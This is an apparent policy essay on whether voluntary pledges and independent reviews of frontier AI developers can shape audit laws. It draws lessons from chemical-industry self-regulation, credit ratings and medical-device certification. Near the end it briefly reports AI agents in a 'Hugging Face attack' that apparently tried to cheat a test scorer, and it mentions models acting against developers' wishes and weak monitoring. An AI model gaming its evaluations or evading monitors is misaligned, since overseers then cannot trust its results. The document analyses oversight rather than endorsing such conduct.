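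The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. A member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction, then credited the programme for it. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably didn't deserve the credit. King and Lenox could make that comparison only because a law required both groups to publish their emissions. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report how often their models misbehave.

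Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that companies chose whether to join, which could distort the comparison in either direction. They tried to correct for this by using pressures on a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. In the published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

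The same researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A different statistical method gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that would save $180 million a year.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that accidents are more visible than routine emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others too, and that this spillover shrank after the industry set up its programme. Members therefore had a shared interest in preventing accidents, whereas routine emissions did less damage to their reputation. If AI companies behave similarly, pledges may do more to prevent public incidents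 than to fix problems that only a developer's own staff can see, such as weak monitoring of internal models.

### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association decided to make outside certification mandatory. Debra Phillips, who ran Responsible Care for the association, explained in the magazine Quality Digest that performance had levelled off in some areas and that few outsiders recognised the programme, which led to calls for independent oversight. Some members objected that certification would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and that nobody had shown it improved performance.

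Independent research may also have influenced the decision. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report found that King and Lenox's work directly helped improve the programme. When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, as Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports. The industry had responded to bad results by strengthening its pledge, as the worked example allows.

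The stronger pledge does not seem to have done much to reduce emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they give little reason to expect an outside auditor to fix a weak programme.

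One reason may be that the certifiers checked whether a company's management system met the programme's specification, with suitable procedures, training and records. A plant could have all of these and still pollute heavily. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured the pollution. An AI audit that confirms only that a developer has a framework and follows it would be closer to the chemical industry's certificate.

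King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They cite researchers who consider the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to supervise than Responsible Care, and it could turn to the government's nuclear regulator. It twice shared its assessment of a company with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A voluntary body backed by a regulator can discipline members in ways a trade association usually can't, partly because competition law limits how far companies may punish one another.

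### When a disaster passes the law

Responsible Care also offers evidence on whether pledges delay legislation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of confidential industry documents by Michael Givel, who concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it failed in at least one important area, chemical process safety. In the month members ratified the programme, an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas killed 24 people. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a process safety rule the following July, less than two weeks after another explosion in Texas killed 17. That November, Congress ordered OSHA to issue such a rule, and the agency finished it in February 1992.

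The industry had already supplied much of the content. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) describes recommended practices from the American Petroleum Institute and an industry consulting group. The consulting group had advised OSHA to regulate how companies managed hazards, because it thought detailed technical specifications would "freeze technology". AI companies now make the same argument. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* noted that OSHA's proposal would give many existing practices the force of federal law.

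Companies therefore influenced the rule without preventing it. They also kept control of the audits, because the rule requires a compliance audit at least every three years but a company's own staff may carry it out.

According to Phillips, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002. This is the association's own estimate, but it suggests that the law came to require most of the pledge within 14 years. AI legislation has moved faster. California passed SB 53 a little over two years after the first White House commitments, although the first compulsory audits in Illinois will come more than four years after those commitments.

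A disaster can lead lawmakers to pass a bill that has been stalled for years, as has happened in other industries. In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid. It had tested the medicine's flavour but not its safety, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed one requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

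Aviation took a little longer. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. After two more airliners collided with military jets in the spring of 1958, Congress created a single agency that August to control American airspace.

The last row of the worked example shows why pledges become less effective after a disaster. The disaster raises the campaign's chance of success to 0.9, so the industry has to remove about 67 units of harm, instead of 40, to stop it. The industry may not have time to do that before legislators vote.

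A disaster makes a law more likely but does not ensure a good one. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever draft is available, so companies and advocates have reason to prepare theirs early. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 killed nobody, but within five months six companies had signed the White House accord and members of Congress had made three major proposals. If a worse incident happens, Congress will be able to choose between a pledge that requires little of auditors and bills that would let the government act on their findings.

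### Insurers and public buyers

A company may also need an audit to get insurance or win a contract. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting American boilers in 1866 and insuring those that passed. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people, and the state introduced binding boiler rules two years later. Many states came to accept inspections by insurers' engineers in place of their own. Insurers had trained inspectors and developed methods before states relied on them, and AI insurers such as AIUC could do the same for AI audits.

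Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Policies also have limits, so an insurer that covers up to $50 million of damage has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Some American insurers have responded to the uncertainty by asking regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which would leave them with no reason to demand an audit.

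Governments can require audits of the companies they buy from without passing a general law. Since 2011 the FedRAMP programme has generally required companies that sell cloud computing to American federal agencies to get a security assessment from an accredited outside firm. Congress wrote the programme, which began as a purchasing condition, into law in 2022. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity for years, found that many did not meet the standard, and in November 2025 began phasing in a scheme that requires outside assessments for more sensitive work.

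A purchasing condition can take effect much sooner than a law, and a developer that wants the contract has a strong reason to cooperate. But the condition covers only what the government buys, which may be one version of one model with its safeguards on. It would not normally cover an unreleased model that only the developer's staff use. The developer typically hires the assessor in these schemes too, and an agency that depends on a few suppliers may hesitate to reject one.

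## How could early independent reviews shape the rules?

Much of the content of the first state laws on frontier AI came from developers' safety frameworks. Independent reviews might influence later laws by showing lawmakers which claims fail, providing terms that drafters can copy, or giving auditors the experience they need to qualify for a licence. A review can also have direct legal consequences, and the first reviews may settle what people expect an audit to cover. The evidence for these effects is thin, because few official documents cite a review of a frontier developer.

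### Showing lawmakers which claims fail

Legislators usually can't check a developer's description of its safeguards, so a review that disproves a specific claim is a better argument for a law than a general suspicion of companies that grade themselves. A precedent from the 1980s involved a much simpler algorithm. American Airlines shared its flight-booking program with other airlines, and an audit found that the program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. During a congressional investigation, the company's president defended this as the competitive reason for building the system. Regulations against the practice eventually followed.

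The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) recounts this case in its July analysis of SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its other examples are a 2016 investigation by journalists into software that predicts whether criminals will reoffend, and a Twitter tool that favoured white faces when it cropped photos. METR had published four reviews involving frontier developers by then, but the committee cites none of them and instead quotes Anthropic's policy proposals at length. The Illinois act has no findings explaining why legislators wanted an audit.

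Congress has heard more from reviewers, mainly since the attack on Hugging Face. METR lists written testimony its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate on 30 September on the attack and wider patterns in AI agents' behaviour. Campaigners also use reviews. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's May report on four companies to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation. However, there is no clear case of a review changing a vote or a clause.

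Reviews could also lead lawmakers to delay binding rules. METR has usually agreed with developers that the immediate risk was low, even when it criticised their reasoning, and busy legislators may remember only that it agreed. Lawmakers also learn less about companies that refuse reviews than about those that invite them.

### Supplying terms that laws can copy

Before a review begins, the developer and the reviewer must agree on what the reviewer may see and publish. Lawmakers can copy these terms instead of inventing new ones.

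Anthropic's own terms for outside review have come closest to becoming binding rules. METR grouped its objections to the February risk report under headings similar to the questions that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets for outside reviewers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments make such reviews compulsory, with much the same questions and freedom to publish. A few weeks later, the California committee reproduced these terms in its analysis.

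However, no legislature has adopted them. The final version of SB 813 lets the developer and the auditor decide what access to allow. The audit clauses in the Illinois act and in July's federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, closely follow California's failed SB 1047. That bill dates from 2024, before METR had reviewed any risk report. The drafters of the later clauses seem to have learned mainly from other legislators. The White House accord could also be a model for a law, as the National Law Review suggests, but it has no standards for auditors.

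Copying terms that a developer helped to write is also risky. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic included about fifteen interviews, but Anthropic's June proposal would entitle evaluators only to "reasonable responses" to relevant questions, and it does not expressly mention interviews or training records. The proposal is more generous than Anthropic's own policy in giving evaluators access to the developer's most capable models. It would also let a government agency act against a developer that gave an evaluator too little time or access.

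### Building a supply of auditors

Legislators hesitate to require audits that hardly anyone can conduct. At least four recent California bills, on subjects from frontier models to companion chatbots, included an audit requirement that was later removed. Business groups told legislators that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may conduct audits and what standards auditors must apply, rather than a lack of interest in audits.

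Voluntary reviews weaken this objection by training people and trying out methods. The reviews may also attract funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to assess risks and investigate incidents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, and that the only thing missing is a system that requires and rewards their work.

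The parts of such a system have to be put in place in the right order. In a 2026 analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan finds that the duties in OpenAI's federal proposal are presented as a list but have to be carried out in sequence, and that audits depend on steps the proposal leaves unstated. A law that required audits next month would therefore produce mostly bad ones.

Early reviewers would have an advantage under a licensing law. The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act text would require applicants for a verifier's licence to submit their methods and staff qualifications, and reviewers who had already worked inside a frontier company could draw on that experience. But applicants would also have to show independence from the AI industry. METR's staff, for example, have close social ties to developers, and developers have given it free access to their models. Officials might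 therefore have to exclude some of the most experienced reviewers or define independence loosely enough to admit them.

### Giving a review legal effect

A developer has more reason to care about a review if it affects what happens in court. According to GovBuddy, an early version of SB 813 would have created a legal presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The final law treats an audit as only one piece of evidence. The law takes effect in January 2027, so no court has applied it yet.

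Credit ratings show how badly things can go when rules rely on independent reviews. From the 1970s, American regulators wrote ratings into rules on how much capital financial firms needed, so a rating agency's opinion had legal consequences. Bond issuers usually paid for the ratings and could choose the agency. Moody's, a leading agency, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

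If an AI audit played a similar role, its auditors would face the same pressure to give a favourable answer. Anthropic itself proposes that complying with federal rules should not be enough to protect a developer from liability under state law. This would give developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but it would also weaken one of the main incentives to volunteer for an audit.

### What Illinois would accept instead of its own audit

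Section 17 of the Illinois act gives audits legal effect in another way. It lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require comparable audits. The state's emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general, must designate the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. To qualify, a federal document must:

- require incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter, though not necessarily to Illinois;
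- aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way; and
- require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.

A developer that chooses this option must declare it. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal rules, but breaking those rules also breaks Illinois law. The state attorney general could therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government had chosen not to enforce, according to *Big tech, meet big oversight*, an analysis by the law firm McDonald Hopkins.

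The audit condition's wording does not quite match the rest of the act. The condition requires a federal audit to cover a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and its incident reporting. Illinois's own auditor instead checks compliance, without directly checking incident reporting. An official who read Section 17 literally could demand more from a federal audit than Illinois demands from its own, while one who focused on the words "substantially equivalent" might accept a federal audit that covered only the framework. The same mismatch appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, so legislators passed the bill without resolving it.

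No current federal scheme appears to qualify. The White House accord is voluntary and does not impose incident-reporting duties comparable to the state's. The July FRONTIER Act would be stricter than Illinois on some incidents, because it counts any loss of control of a model, whereas Illinois counts only cases that cause death or injury. Its audits are harder to compare because the requirements depend on the developer's size. A developer that earns $1 billion a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI would be subject to the Illinois audit, but the federal bill would require only a yearly check of its framework, which is narrower. A developer ten times as large would also need a licensed verifier to judge its safeguards, which is stricter than the Illinois audit. The agency might have to accept the same federal law for one company and reject it for the other, and Section 17 does not clearly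 explain how.

The July bill would override the Illinois audit anyway, so Section 17 would matter more under November's revision, which would keep more protective state laws in force. The draft SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, so Illinois officials would have to decide whether the evaluators' work counted as a "third-party" audit. A stricter federal system could fail the test because it did not use hired auditors.

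Early reviews could help officials settle these questions. If most reviewers had by then examined whether developers' risk assessments were sound, the agency could reasonably expect the same of a federal audit. If reviewers had mostly checked procedures, a company could more easily argue that a procedural audit was equivalent.

### Deciding what an audit normally covers

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define them. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar phrase, and would also have officials consider existing best practices when they set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments. Since no such standards exist yet for frontier AI, the first auditors will strongly influence what the phrase means.

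In its reviews, METR normally describes the access it had, discloses whether the developer could veto publication, and comments on the redactions. If other reviewers adopt these good habits, people will notice when a later audit leaves these details out.

On 4 September, Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026), three sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, called on developers to agree on a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation. If developers agreed, the access they gave the verifiers could set a precedent for a later law.

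Early audits could also influence the law in Illinois through the state agency's first annual report. The agency must publish it by January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins, and include any changes it recommends to the act. For example, it could use the first audit reports to show that auditors needed better access. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Marta Ziosi and co-authors similarly expect California's early choices in applying SB 53, its law on safety frameworks, to guide how the state manages AI risks for years.

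But METR has done most of the early work, and it has concentrated on models that act against their developers' wishes and on automated research. Auditors who copied METR closely might examine those subjects well but give less attention to biological weapons, which the Illinois act also covers.

### One finding under three kinds of rule

In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, though METR agreed that the risk was very low. The same finding would have very different consequences depending on the law.

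A compliance auditor would first look at what Anthropic had promised. The company had promised to publish risk reports, and it published this one. The auditor might record that Anthropic had miscounted one of the 16 survey responses, but would probably still find substantial compliance. The weak argument would count against Anthropic only if it had promised a particular standard of evidence in its framework, and the fines in the Illinois act discourage such promises.

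A substantive auditor would ask whether the risk was acceptably low, and METR thought it was. However, METR based that view mostly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. A law would need to specify whether an auditor may do this. If the auditor could use only the developer's evidence, Anthropic would probably fail. Anthropic would pass if any reliable evidence were allowed, but the auditor should still recommend a better way to measure the risk. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier would probably record the weakness to protect its licence.

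If the government could block a release, the result would depend on who had to prove what. One option in Anthropic's June proposal would let an agency act if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time or access, or if either of them had found a significant risk of catastrophe. A suggested safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. METR's finding meets none of these conditions, so the agency could not act. The finding would also not justify an emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act, because such an order requires an imminent risk.

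Under a licensing system, an official could refuse approval until the developer made a convincing safety argument. But some of the evidence that reassured METR came from months of public use, so an official could not have had it before the release.

| Rule | Question | Likely result of METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did Anthropic do what it promised? | Pass, with a counting error on record |
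| Substantive audit | Is the risk acceptably low? | Pass if the auditor may use outside evidence, with advice to improve the method |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Is there evidence of serious danger? | No grounds to act |
| Approval before release | Has Anthropic shown that the model is safe enough? | Possible delay until it supplies better evidence |

METR's review took more than seven weeks, so a licensing office that waited for it would have delayed a model that METR did not consider dangerous in this respect. But licensing would have required Anthropic to fix its method before using it on a stronger model, which none of the other rules would guarantee.

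### Private auditors, licensed verifiers or government examiners

Lawmakers also have to decide who should conduct the audits. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under a public overseer modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They also want funding for public analysis of audit quality. That analysis could start before any overseer exists.

This design assumes that an inspector can tell a careful audit from a careless one. Early reviews would support that assumption if separate teams with the same access usually reached the same conclusion, or if a second team could trace a disagreement to a particular mistake. Nobody knows yet whether either would happen, because two teams have rarely examined the same confidential evidence separately.

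A more ambitious design relies on competition. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would remove those that missed its targets.

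Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, promotes a version of this idea. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that competing verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the July FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. The bill would require officials to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

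Catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are good. Suppose two verifiers each oversee five developers for five years, or 25 developer-years each. One is careless, and each of its developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The other is careful and keeps that chance at 0.2%. The careless verifier has a 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, chance of a clean record, compared with about 95% for the careful one. The government would probably see no difference between them until a catastrophe happened.

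Europe's system for certifying medical devices is a cautionary example. Manufacturers choose from competing private certifiers that governments have approved. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not order tests of the implants. In 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, French officials discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone.

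Industry groups have other objections. The Business Software Alliance calls a state system for licensing verifiers "premature". TechNet told California legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own versions, which could leave developers with incompatible standards. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators partly on the rigour of their published reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones in the most serious cases. That would remove much of the competition for clients, but evaluators could still compete for good ratings.

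Early reviews would strengthen the case for competing verifiers if they showed that some methods find many more problems than others, and that the government could measure the difference by counting minor failures. METR's report on four companies included 44 incidents, which suggests that minor failures are common enough to count. But METR avoided comparing the companies, and a verifier that looked harder would find more incidents, so officials could not just reward the verifier with the lowest count.

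Under a third design, government examiners would work inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors. Examiners do not need a developer's goodwill to keep their jobs, and the law can let them demand documents. But they can still fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from government supervisors, roughly three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

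| Design | Who chooses the auditor | What early reviews would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditors under a public overseer | Usually the developer | Separate teams reach similar conclusions, and inspectors can recognise careless work |
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Some methods find far more problems, and the government can measure this without waiting for a disaster |
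| Government examiners inside companies | The government | Serious problems come to light only through a constant presence or powers that private reviewers lack |

The reviews so far most support having reviewers work inside a company for a long time. METR found a non-obvious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week exercise, and needed eleven weeks to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. But METR is not a government body, so these results support deep access more than government employment. Government examiners would have a clearer advantage if reviewers repeatedly reported that developers had withheld important evidence, though a private reviewer who agrees to confidentiality may not be able to report that.

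The designs can also be combined. Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually supplement private ones or even replace them. A government could start by having a few examiners repeat some private audits, then hire more if the examiners kept finding problems the auditors had missed.

### How early reviews could do harm

A bad early review may be worse than none if lawmakers copy its weaknesses. For example, a narrow scope could become normal. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report covered only the section on automated research. Anthropic later discovered the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters and revised its rating in another part of the report. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low could easily have assumed that METR had checked the filters too.

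Developers also have an incentive to offer reviewers terms that suit themselves while no law applies. A company could limit a review to two weeks and to questions about one model, and keep a veto over publication. If several reviewers accepted, the company could later tell legislators that these terms were established best practice and that anything more would disrupt a working system. The vague wording in the Illinois act makes that argument easier.

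An audit can also make people less careful. Customers might trust a product more, and officials might ask fewer questions, because they believe somebody else has checked it. PIP's certificate helped the company partly because most people did not know how little the inspectors had tested.

Supporters of early reviews have good replies to some of these objections. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its scope and its AI Assurance Level, and they want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. These rules would help careful readers, but a company may still advertise only that it passed.

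Review terms have not steadily become more favourable to developers. Anthropic gained a veto over METR's reviews in early 2026, but in METR's report on four companies, none of the companies had the right to approve the public text. Without reviews, legislators would start from the developers' own frameworks and whatever the developers chose to disclose, which would not be neutral either.

Courts do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In 1928 two American tugboats missed storm warnings because their radios did not work, and they lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise decide that AI auditors should have asked for more than was customary. Such a ruling would help after an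 accident only if someone could show that the missing check would probably have prevented it.

Legislators can prevent much of the harm by setting minimum requirements for scope and access, scheduling regular revisions, and giving an audit legal weight only for the risks it examined. The last measure is particularly important because a narrow review does the most damage when it protects a developer from responsibility for something the reviewer never checked.

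### Do incidents and politics matter more?

Politicians mostly cite incidents when they explain why they want new rules. When SB 813 became law in September, Senator Jerry McNerney's office pointed to that week's news about AI agents and to a recommendation from the governor's expert panel. Rep. Ted Lieu's office calls the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic "warning shots". Rep. Lori Trahan's office quotes her as wanting Congress to act "before the next major incident". None of the three relies mainly on a published review of a developer's safety claims.

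But incidents don't explain every change in the rules. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and California's legislators weakened SB 813 after the attack. According to the Business Software Alliance, amendments on 24 August removed a planned state commission and the state's duty to write safety standards, and made clear that developers did not have to hire a verifier. Lobbying, bargaining and the governor's likely response may have influenced that bill more than reviews or incidents did.

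Incidents probably affect the timing of legislation more than reviews do, but reviews can influence its content. The Hugging Face attack shows why an accurate explanation matters. OpenAI said its agents were trying to get the solutions to a test, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to cheat the scorer. Lawmakers who accepted OpenAI's explanation might focus on keeping tests secure. If METR is right, lawmakers should also ask whether training teaches models to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar attacks as agents improve.

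OpenAI chose to let those investigators in, but another developer might refuse. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argue in a Common Dreams article that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. If Congress created one before the next serious incident, lawmakers could learn what went wrong without needing the developer's permission.
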